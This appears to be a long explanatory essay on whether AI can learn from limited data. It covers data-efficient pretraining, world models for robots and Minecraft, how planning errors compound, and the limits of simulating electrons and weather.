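AI companies had little reason to use data sparingly while they could always collect more text, but that is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power companies use to train models on such text quadruples each year. The researchers therefore asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power.

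The study used 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. The usual ways to learn more from a fixed amount of text are to repeat it and to enlarge the model. With too many repetitions or too many parameters, a model memorised the text and got worse at predicting other text.

Kim and colleagues reduced the memorising by setting *weight decay*, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero, to about 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text, then averaged the models' predictions. Three models averaged this way did better than the team estimated a single infinitely large model would.

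Combining these methods could match the standard approach with 5.17 times less data. That figure is an estimate for infinitely many, infinitely large models, but a single small model can keep much of the benefit. One trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage. In further training of an already trained model on mathematical text, the researchers' approach needed 17.5 times less data.

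The contest in qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) has similar rules. Entrants get 100 million tokens and as much computing power as they like, and the entry with the lowest loss on unseen text wins. A group of models with 18 billion parameters in total matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

This way of counting makes small improvements look large. In *q0* (2026), which uses the same measure, the ordinary models' loss falls only from 3.05 to 2.97 when the training data grows from 1 billion to 1.4 billion tokens. An entrant who made the same 0.08 improvement could therefore report that the saving had risen from tenfold to fourteenfold.

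The BabyLM Challenge gives entrants 100 million words and, since 2025, has limited them to ten passes through the text. Many teams tried ordering the text to help the model learn, such as from easy to hard, but the teams that changed the network's design or the way it trained did best. The organisers had hoped to test the models by giving them instructions, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't learn reliably in context.

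Researchers have also tried to get more out of a small amount of real text by adding synthetic data. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite each document 32 times, which helped as much as training on 1.48 times as much real text. The figure rose to 1.8 times when the model instead inserted explanations between the parts of each document. But the model that wrote the synthetic text, Meta's Llama 3.1, had itself trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The researchers argue that the gain doesn't come only from Llama's knowledge, and they expect the method to work without a stronger model's help.

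A more ambitious idea is to train a network on artificial patterns, such as nested brackets or cellular automata, before training it on human text. A computer can generate as many of these patterns as needed. If they gave the network a useful inductive bias, it would need less human text.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that spending computing power on the patterns never beat spending the same amount on ordinary text, even when the network had to reread the same 100 million tokens. Extra computing power spent on the patterns helped when the network had only 50 or 100 million tokens to read, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. They also reproduced a 5.4% improvement from an earlier study, but it disappeared when they chose better random starting values for the network.

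All these savings are small compared with the gap between AI models and people. Even if a tenfold saving also worked for the largest models, one that now trains on 50 trillion tokens would still need 5 trillion, which is 25,000 times a person's 200 million.

### Better data or better algorithms

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes an experiment that Patel ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, to find out where recent progress came from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building and training a language model and a published collection of training text, then trained small models using different combinations of method and text. To reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests, models needed 12 times less computing power with the 2025 text than with the 2019 text. The newer method reduced the computing power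 needed by a factor of only 3.7.

These numbers measure savings in computing power, not data. If parameters and tokens shrink by the same proportion, a twelvefold saving in computing power means about 3.5 times fewer tokens. Much of the better text also came from filtering a larger collection, which someone had to gather first. *AutoData* (2026) describes a contest to train a small model quickly, in which switching from one filtered collection to another cut training time by about 27%.

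The experiment covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning then teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Patel and Han didn't measure how much that second stage contributed to recent progress. Their models were also very small, and some algorithmic improvements help mainly with large ones.

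Patel thinks AI could automate much of the work on data. Most of the improvement in the public collections came from better filtering and better synthetic text, and was the work of AI researchers with no special knowledge of law or medicine. This argument is more convincing for general reading material than for practice at particular jobs, where he says companies still pay experts in each field.

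### When a computer can mark the work

A learner can be very inefficient and still succeed if examples take almost no effort to produce. AlphaZero, for example, played 44 million games of chess against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

Mathematics is similar, because a computer can check a proof. According to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians at Anthropic, working with Claude, then proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. 虎嗅网 reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Neither result needed new measurements of the physical world.

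The models still needed existing data, and had learned mathematics from human textbooks and papers before they began to practise. Patel explains that this kind of training works only if a model already has some chance of finding the right answer. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a checker will find about ten good solutions in 10,000 attempts for the model to learn from, but if one in a trillion succeeds, it will almost certainly find none.

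Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence is coming. Yet he thinks the main things AI now lacks are specialist know-how, systems that connect it to real work, and experiments. Robots are an obvious example, because their practice takes time and wears out parts.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI-3 test comes closer to measuring how quickly an AI learns something new. It puts an AI agent in a series of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to work out what its actions do and how to win. The score also depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%.

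By November, ARC Prize had verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so how quickly an AI learns depends on the software around it as well as on the model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

These scores are evidence that AI can learn without huge numbers of examples, since the agent gets very little data within each game. But AI companies had eight months to prepare, and ARC Prize publishes some of the games, so the companies' models may have practised on similar ones. The games are also unusually easy to experiment in, because they respond at once and a mistake wastes only a few moves. A shipyard apprentice, by contrast, may wait weeks to find out that a weld was bad.

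In late November, Patel suggested measuring AI progress by how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, and named this as one of the main areas where people are still ahead. By then, people had already lost most of that lead in small puzzle games. A long commercial game would be a harder test because the player has to remember and build on events from many hours earlier.

### Why Patel changed his mind

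In June, Patel left open whether AI systems that learn so inefficiently could do the research needed to fix that inefficiency. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. He now expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

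He still hasn't concluded that AI learns efficiently. Later that month he was still saying that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't edit his videos. He was impressed by how fast AI had improved at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any high school competition problems, in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they were solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

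Patel agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But he thinks AI research depends less on these abilities than mathematics does. Mathematicians care about a conjecture mostly for the understanding a proof may bring, whereas an AI company is happy with any trick that makes training cheaper, even if nobody knows why it works. An AI that tried thousands of ideas from neighbouring fields could be very valuable. He also cites the research organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

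The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because checking a proof is quick and conclusive, while testing an idea about training means training a model. A small model takes little compute to train, but the results may not hold for a large one. Sometimes they do. *AutoData* notes that Muon, a training method that came out of contests with tiny models, now competes with the standard method for large ones. But the benefit that Stern and colleagues found from artificial patterns at 100 million tokens had disappeared at a billion.

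Sample efficiency is at least easy to measure for text. An automated researcher could train a model on 100 million tokens, check its loss on text it wasn't trained on, change something, and repeat the process thousands of times inside a data centre. AI should be good at this kind of work if Patel's argument is right. But these tests wouldn't answer Reed's objection that learning methods need testing on varied real problems.

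## How AI systems learn models of the world

An AI that can predict the results of its actions can compare thousands of plans on a computer and carry out only the best one. This would greatly reduce the real-world practice it needs, provided that the predictions are accurate and that making them accurate takes less real data than the practice they replace.

A system that makes such predictions has a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers define the term loosely. Programmers can write a simulator by hand, as they did for the virtual kitchens of RoboCasa, where researchers test robot software. A neural network can learn from recordings to predict what comes next, either as video or in a compressed form. A language model may also contain a partial model of the world, even though its developers only trained it to predict text. *From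 Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found a map of the world in the numbers a network uses to represent words. But a map of where places are doesn't predict what an action would do, and a system needs that prediction to plan.

### Training a model and planning with it

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained a family of world models for robots at Meta. Their data are recordings of robots at work, with camera images, the position of the arm and the commands it received. A separate network turns each image into a *latent state*, a set of numbers that summarises the image. The world model learns to predict the next one:

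ẑ(t+1) = g(z, s, a)

Here z stands for the latent states up to time t, s for the arm's positions, a for its actions, and g for the network. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its prediction and the actual next latent state. To predict further ahead, the network takes its own prediction as input and predicts again.

Planning starts with a photograph of the finished task, such as a cup in its new place. A program draws many random sequences of actions, and the world model predicts where each would lead. The program scores each sequence by how close its predicted final latent state is to the photograph's. It then draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, its cameras record the result, and the search begins again from there.

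Predicting latent states saves a lot of computation because the network doesn't have to generate every leaf on a tree behind the robot. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that an earlier Meta model took about 16 seconds to plan each action this way, while a comparable method that generated images took about four minutes.

Developers can also train a second network by reinforcement learning on a world model's predictions, so that the second network can later act without a long search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber with first making this work at scale from images, and traces the design back to 1990.

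### Diamonds from recorded play

Dreamer 4, an AI from Google DeepMind, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing it. Minecraft's worlds consist of blocks that players dig up and turn into tools, and an experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that Dreamer was given 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing.

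The world model first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. Next, the team added parts that imitated the players and predicted when they would complete a task, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, Dreamer practised inside the world model and improved on the behaviour it had copied.

The team then tested Dreamer in 1,000 real games, each an hour long and set in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found diamonds in only 0.7%. The team also helped Dreamer by giving it the intermediate tasks in order. Still, it made iron pickaxes more often than a version of Google's Gemma 3 model that only imitated the players, which made one in 11% of games. Practice in the world model helped most with the hardest tasks.

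Much of this knowledge can come from video alone. Hafner and colleagues trained another version on all the video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. Its predictions of what actions would do reached 85% of the full version's quality on one measure and 100% on another, with zero set at the quality of a model that never saw any actions. They also withheld all the actions from two parts of the game that look very different from the rest, and the model still reached 76% to 80% of the full version's quality there.

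With 100 hours of recorded actions, the model could connect buttons with their effects fairly well, and it learned the rest from watching. This suggests that watching can replace some practice. But the same buttons do much the same things everywhere in Minecraft, while a welder's movements have different effects on different metals, so 100 hours might not be enough to learn welding.

### World models for robots

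Meta's researchers tried a similar mixture on real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network that first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, which is over eight times as long as a 20-year-old has been awake. It then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to learn what a robot arm's actions do. According to *World Models* (2026), it could then plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, without any task-specific training or reward.

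RoboJEPA builds on an updated version of the network trained on video, and uses far more robot data: 6,692 hours with recorded actions, from 12 kinds of robot. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere. A rival system that follows written instructions succeeded in 53% of attempts at the last task but never at lifting, perhaps because the word "lift" was rare in its training data. Zholus and colleagues warn that the two systems are not directly comparable.

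More computing power helped in a predictable way. They found that the prediction error L follows a formula:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and A, α and γ are constants. E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power. The largest models' error is already close to E, so a company that only bought more chips would gain little. But E fell when Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, and more varied data might lower it further.

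A better design can also help. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a scene as a set of objects, whereas V-JEPA 2.1 uses a grid of patches. Slot-JEPA completed 86.1% of a set of planning tasks for a robot arm, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Changing only the part of V-JEPA 2.1 that makes the predictions raised its score to 58.3%. An inductive bias towards objects seems useful because the world contains many objects.

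Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced in *Genie 4*, generates worlds with sound that a user can walk around in. The scenes stay coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in the public version of its predecessor, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026). That is long enough to practise a short task such as opening a door, but much too short for a long one such as building a ship. Google's Gemini models help keep events in a sensible order, so that a kitchen fire leads to smoke and then to sprinklers. But Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift, according to Popular AI's *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026).

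### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must contain a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals, even when its developers didn't build one in.

The theorem assumes that the agent's environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two possible actions and that the probabilities of their results never change.

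The agent receives a goal, which can be a chain of up to n subgoals or a choice between such chains, and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. Its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve. Richens and colleagues show how to work out, from the agent's choices alone, an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most:

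|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on giving the agent a series of bets. Suppose the agent is a robot that sometimes drops a cup when it picks one up. A tester gives it the goal of picking up the cup 100 times and either dropping it at most 30 times or dropping it more than 30 times. The robot's first action has to show which of the two it is aiming for. By repeating this with numbers other than 30, the tester can find where the robot switches from one aim to the other. If it switches at about 20, the tester can infer that it drops the cup about 20% of the time. A robot whose choices didn't reflect the true rate would fail too often to meet the theorem's conditions.

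The guarantee is fairly loose. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for an event with a probability of 50% could be off by about 7.5 percentage points, and reducing that error to one point would take chains of more than 5,500 subgoals. For an event with a probability of 1%, the error could be 1.5 points, so the agent might behave as if the event never happened. Rare events may ruin a plan, and Richens and colleagues likewise note that such an agent needn't have learned about them.

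They also prove that an agent needs no world model if it only cares about the immediate result of its next action. For example, a person can always press the better of two buttons without knowing how often either one works.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. It also shows that an agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required. For partly random agents, though, the new proof requires δ to be below one half.

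Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. Where such a model is unattainable, they expect the agent to have to learn partly by interacting with the world, which it can do only as fast as real events happen. This partly supports Reed, because a superintelligence that could carry out almost any long task in a shipyard would have to know a great deal about what happens in shipyards.

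But the theorem holds wherever that knowledge came from. The agent could have read it, inferred it from old measurements or learned it by dropping cups, so Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the theorem too. The theorem also covers only agents that do well at a whole family of goals, so a system that needs just one plan to work could know much less.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

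An accurate predictor may still lack the knowledge needed to solve a new problem. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). It predicted the planets' paths almost perfectly, even for solar systems outside its training data (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

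Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on some examples of the force on a planet, so that it would predict that force. Newton's law gives the force from the two masses and the distance between them, but the network's predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that described the predictions, they got a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that directly received the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

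They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves usually proposed legal ones. But when they trained a network further to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. It had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to continue the game.

Liu and colleagues argued that the design of the orbit experiment caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never learned this well, so it couldn't accurately work out the distances it needed to find Newton's law.

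In a simpler version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. When the network received the last 100 positions, it learned to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. When it received only the last two, its internal numbers encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly. Two positions aren't enough to fit an ellipse, so the network had to compute how the planet's velocity was changing, which is close to computing the force.

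So transformers can represent something like Newton's force, and a small change in design may decide whether they do. But Liu and colleagues chose to show the network two positions because they already knew Newton's law needs only two. They also kept the strength of the sun's gravity the same in every example, so their network couldn't have learned how the force depends on mass. And they looked for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use it for a new task.

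The ellipse-fitting network also made better long-range predictions than the one that had found the force, because using more positions made it less sensitive to noise. A company that picked the network with the best predictions would have picked Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force. The ellipses are good enough for predicting more orbits of the same kind, but they don't help predict what happens when a spacecraft fires its engine.

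The orbit experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, because Vafa's network had no goals and took no actions. The two papers also use different standards for what counts as a world model. Richens and colleagues count any accurate table of what each action leads to, even if it contains no general law. Such a table is enough for an agent in a small, unchanging environment, but a superintelligence designing a new kind of machine would need knowledge that still holds in situations missing from its table.

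An AI could deliberately search for such laws, for instance by trying many network designs and preferring short formulas. Neither experiment tests how well a superintelligence would do this, but they show that low prediction error on familiar data isn't enough to tell whether an AI has found such a law.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a world model has a 1% chance of getting each step wrong and never recovers from a mistake. It would predict ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. To have an even chance of predicting all 24,000 actions that lead to a Minecraft diamond, it would need an error rate of about one in 35,000 steps.

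The *simulation lemma* turns this reasoning into a guarantee about plans. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a version of it in 2002. In a simple form, an agent can earn between 0 and 1 point per step for H steps. The model knows how many points each state is worth, but its probability for any set of next states can be wrong by up to ε. Then for any plan, the difference between the predicted total V̂ and the true total V is at most:

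|V̂ − V| ≤ ε × H(H − 1) ÷ 2

After t steps, the chance that real events have departed from the predicted ones is at most t × ε. Once they have, each step can add up to one point of error. Adding up these chances over all the steps gives the formula, which is why the possible error grows with the square of the plan's length.

With ε = 0.01, the model's estimate for a ten-step plan could be off by up to 0.45 points out of 10, and for a 100-step plan by up to 49.5 out of 100. At 201 steps, the permitted error equals the maximum score of 201, so the guarantee is useless. The errors can add up when comparing plans, because the model might overestimate one and underestimate another. Over 100 steps, the plan that looks best could score 99 points less than the best one.

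This is a worst case, and errors matter less in many real systems. A model can get a marble's path around a bowl wrong and still predict correctly that it will end up at the bottom, though in a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. Replanning after each new observation also helps, because the next plan starts from what was observed instead of what was predicted. It can't undo a step already taken, so it works better for moving a cup, which can be moved again, than for cutting a steel plate.

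Errors do accumulate in practice. In the simplest version of Liu and colleagues' orbit model, tiny errors added up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to handle slightly wrong input. RoboJEPA needed a similar fix. When its models were trained to predict only two steps ahead, smaller ones often beat larger ones at reaching around an obstacle. When they were trained on ten steps, the larger models did clearly better.

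### Why a strong planner finds its model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan that its model rates highest, and a plan can get a high rating because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 50 points, and the model's ratings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-rated plan will appear to be worth about 82 points. With a million such plans, the top-rated one will still be worth 50 points but will appear to be worth about 99.

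Real plans vary in quality, so searching more will often find a better one. Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 relies on a glitch that makes it look wonderful. A search through ten plans has only a 0.1% chance of including one of these, but a search through 100,000 will almost certainly include one and choose it. Reed expects the same problem from Goodhart's law, and a more powerful planner can make it worse.

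Earlier models of Minecraft show what such a glitch might look like. Hafner and colleagues had people play inside a world model called Oasis. After a player placed a few blocks, the model would quickly fill in the rest of a large structure. An AI that practised in Oasis could wrongly learn that it can build a wall by placing three blocks and waiting.

Training can also make a world model too optimistic. If Dreamer's world model had learned mostly from recordings in which players succeeded, it might have predicted success whatever the agent did. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained its predictions on an ordinary sample of play. They also hid the agent's current task from the part of the model that predicts what happens next, so that it couldn't predict a diamond just because the agent was looking for one.

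One remedy is to estimate uncertainty by training several models on the same data, then mark down any plan for which their predictions differ. This catches many errors in situations the data barely covers. It misses errors that all the models share, and models trained on the same recordings are likely to share some. For example, if no recording shows a diner noticing old fish, all the models may predict that old fish causes no problems.

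Another way to limit these errors is to keep imagined plans short. Dreamer starts each plan from a moment in a real recording, and a separate part of the network estimates the value of what happens after the plan ends. The model has fewer steps in which to make mistakes, but the value estimate can also be wrong. Hafner and colleagues also penalise the agent for straying too far from how people played. This keeps the agent where the world model is most reliable, but makes it harder to discover a strategy that no player tried.

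Fresh real-world data helps correct errors that the other methods miss. If an agent tries a plan that its model overrated and fails, developers can add the failure to the training data, making the next model less likely to repeat the mistake. Dreamer 4's predecessor learned this way, by playing Minecraft itself. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every trained agent found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. The two systems worked under different conditions, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the real practice helped.

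A superintelligence would probably be much better than Dreamer at noticing when a prediction looks too good to be true. It could then test only the doubtful steps of a plan, or choose a plan that avoids them. That would save a lot of experiments, but it would only catch mistakes the system had some reason to suspect.

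## What can be computed in advance about matter, weather and people

A world model learned from recordings may contain the wrong rules. Physicists already know the right ones for nearly everything people deal with in daily life, and an AI can read them in a textbook. Even with the right rules, the AI could fail to predict what a particular crystal, storm or person will do, because the calculation may take too long, a tiny error at the start may grow into a large one, or the answer may depend on a fact the AI has no way to know.

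### Exact answers about electrons

titotal, who works in computational physics, uses the example of the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. The gap helps determine the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle, anyone who knows the positions of the atoms can work out the gap from one equation, which Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926.

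Electrons repel each other, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. An exact solution therefore needs a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions. Two electrons have a million possible arrangements, and the 28 electrons in the smallest unit of table salt have 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

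Chemists can shrink the problem by letting the electrons occupy only a limited set of states. *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest exact calculation of this kind up to that time, for a single magnesium atom. Its 12 electrons can fill 100 states in about 10¹⁵ ways, and the calculation took 1,500 machines in a supercomputer 8.6 hours. A new way of compressing the numbers cut the memory required from 112,000 terabytes to 457. But 24 electrons can fill 200 states in about 6 × 10³⁰ ways, six million billion times as many, and no compression of that sort would offset that increase.

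So physicists approximate. *Density functional theory* (DFT) keeps track only of how many electrons there are, on average, around each point. It would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one term, which covers how electrons avoid each other, but researchers have to choose among hundreds of approximate formulas. A more accurate method called GW treats the interactions between electrons in more detail. The time a simple DFT calculation takes grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for GW grows with the fourth power. titotal assumes that a material with 100 electrons takes one minute with DFT and 100 minutes with GW on a small supercomputer:

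| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | almost 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

titotal asked how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any given material to within 1%, and answered that no known method could do it at all. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, used several million processor hours to test four versions of GW. They tried the most accurate version only on crystals with up to six atoms in their repeating unit, and it missed the measured gap by 0.3 electronvolts on average. Silicon's gap is about 1.1 electronvolts, so 1% of it would be 0.011. Some of the error may be in the measurements, though. Großmann and colleagues consider their best calculations good enough to show which published measurements are doubtful.

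### Learning chemistry from computed data

In 2023, titotal was unsure whether machine learning would improve the accuracy of these methods. It has since helped a good deal. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a neural network trained to supply the missing formula in DFT. On a standard collection of chemistry tests, Skala's average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.2 for the best of the slower methods in the comparison. Its running time still grows only with the cube of the number of electrons.

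Chemists usually aim for an error of one kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five. Skala's average error on one standard set of barriers is 1.75 kilocalories per mole, which corresponds to a factor of about 19. This is accurate enough to tell a fast reaction from one too slow to be useful, but a chemist who needs to know whether a batch will take an hour or a day should still run the reaction.

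Interatomic potentials save even more time by leaving out the electrons. They are neural networks that predict the forces on atoms from the atoms' positions. *UMA* (2025) describes a family of them from Meta, trained on half a billion atomic structures.

The training data for all these systems came mostly from other computations. Skala was trained on about 400,000 energy differences computed with slower, more accurate methods. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, ran more than 140 million DFT calculations to create training data for interatomic potentials, using billions of processor hours. An AI in a data centre could produce more of this data without a laboratory. The claim in *Understanding AI* that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data is weaker in chemistry than in most fields, because chemists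 know the underlying equation and can get closer to its solution by using more computing power. They did need measurements to find out which approximations to trust, and a potential trained on DFT inherits DFT's errors, however many examples it is trained on.

Like other learned models, these are less reliable outside their training data. Skala learned only from molecules and single atoms. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, applied it to solids. It predicted band gaps about as well as widely used slower methods, but consistently underestimated the size of crystals. Trushin and Kühne (2026), in *Beyond the Ground State*, tested it on molecules that have absorbed energy, which were also absent from its training data. Skala predicted the energies of small molecules more accurately than three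 older formulas, but one of those formulas was still better for molecules in which an electron moves from one end to the other.

Better physics can help as much as more data. *Band edges and d levels approaching GW accuracy at semilocal cost* (Nagai, Iwase and Shinagawa, 2026) adds a correction to DFT that typically increases computing time by 20–40%. On 454 crystals, its average error in the band gap was 0.44 electronvolts, which is smaller than the error of the simplest version of GW and within 0.1 to 0.2 electronvolts of the best versions. If the extra time stayed at 40% for titotal's 1,000 electrons, the calculation would take about a day instead of two years. Nagai and colleagues fitted none of the correction's numbers to measured gaps, but they chose some of its rules based on how well they worked on the test crystals. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic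 bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) also reports accuracy close to GW's, using a machine-learned correction.

None of this reaches 1%. titotal argues that people who expect a superintelligence to reach 1% can't know that this is possible, because mathematics limits how accurate an answer can be in a given time. That is true, but nobody knows where the limit is for most problems, and some that looked hopeless have turned out to be manageable.

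One of these is the FeMo-cofactor, the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms with which some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers had suggested that ordinary computers couldn't calculate how its electrons behave, and made a model of it a standard target for quantum computers, which can represent many arrangements of electrons at once. The model has 113 electrons and 152 states they can occupy, which allows about 3 × 10³⁶ arrangements. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, used ordinary computers to estimate the model's lowest energy to within about one kilocalorie per mole, where an earlier attempt had been off by about 63. They realised that the hard part was choosing among many fairly simple candidate solutions, so they ranked these with quick methods and spent most of their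 effort on the best few. The model leaves out most of the surrounding protein and the motion of the atoms, so this accuracy doesn't yet extend to the cofactor in a real bacterium.

Inexact answers can also be useful. Suppose a company has 100,000 candidate materials, of which 100 would work, and a simulation that correctly accepts 90% of the good ones and wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. The company would then test 90 good materials and 999 bad ones in the laboratory. More than nine in ten of the tests would fail, but the company would make about 12 materials for each success, instead of about 1,000 without the simulation. Luise and colleagues write that in real screening, too, a large fraction of the candidates selected by simulation fail in the laboratory. A superintelligence with a better simulation would need fewer tests, and for many purposes it could stop at the first material that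 was good enough.

### When there is no shortcut

Zhai and colleagues succeeded because their problem had a simple structure that others had missed. In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram argues that even an AI won't always find such a structure. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if its outcome can't be found with much less work than going through it step by step.

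His favourite examples are cellular automata with a single row of black and white cells. Under one rule, called rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and otherwise turns white. This rule has a shortcut. After 1,024 steps, a cell will be black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start, and otherwise white. One comparison therefore replaces about a million updates.

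Rule 30 is almost as simple. A cell turns black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was, but not both. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks partly random. Wolfram discovered this only by running the rule on a computer.

Wolfram also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of an automaton's behaviour and asked it to continue new ones. It got the simple parts right but the details of the complicated parts wrong. The network had only about 800,000 parameters, so its failure isn't much evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Wolfram's broader argument depends on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that natural processes and the minds studying them do computations of at most equivalent sophistication. This proposed principle doesn't prove that there is no shortcut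 for predicting a particular storm or protein.

He also thinks that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", facts about it that are easy to work out. The pressure in a tyre, for instance, depends simply on the temperature and the amount of air, even though nobody can follow each molecule. He suspects that AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins have found some pockets that people didn't know about. They do less well on proteins with complicated shapes, but a biologist often needs only the general shape, not the exact position of every atom. Much of engineering is building things whose important behaviour falls in such a pocket. A clock's designer chooses parts that make the time easy to predict without tracking how each atom in the case vibrates.

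Irreducibility also wouldn't prevent simulation, because a computer can still run through the steps. It can simulate centuries of planetary orbits in moments. Whether a simulation can replace an experiment depends on whether it is faster than the real thing. In titotal's example, GW would take 19,000 years to calculate the band gap of a crystal with 10,000 electrons, so it is much quicker to make the crystal and measure it.

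### Weather and growing errors

Some systems are easy to simulate but hard to predict because small errors grow quickly. If an error starts at size δ and grows exponentially at a rate λ, the forecast remains useful for about

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

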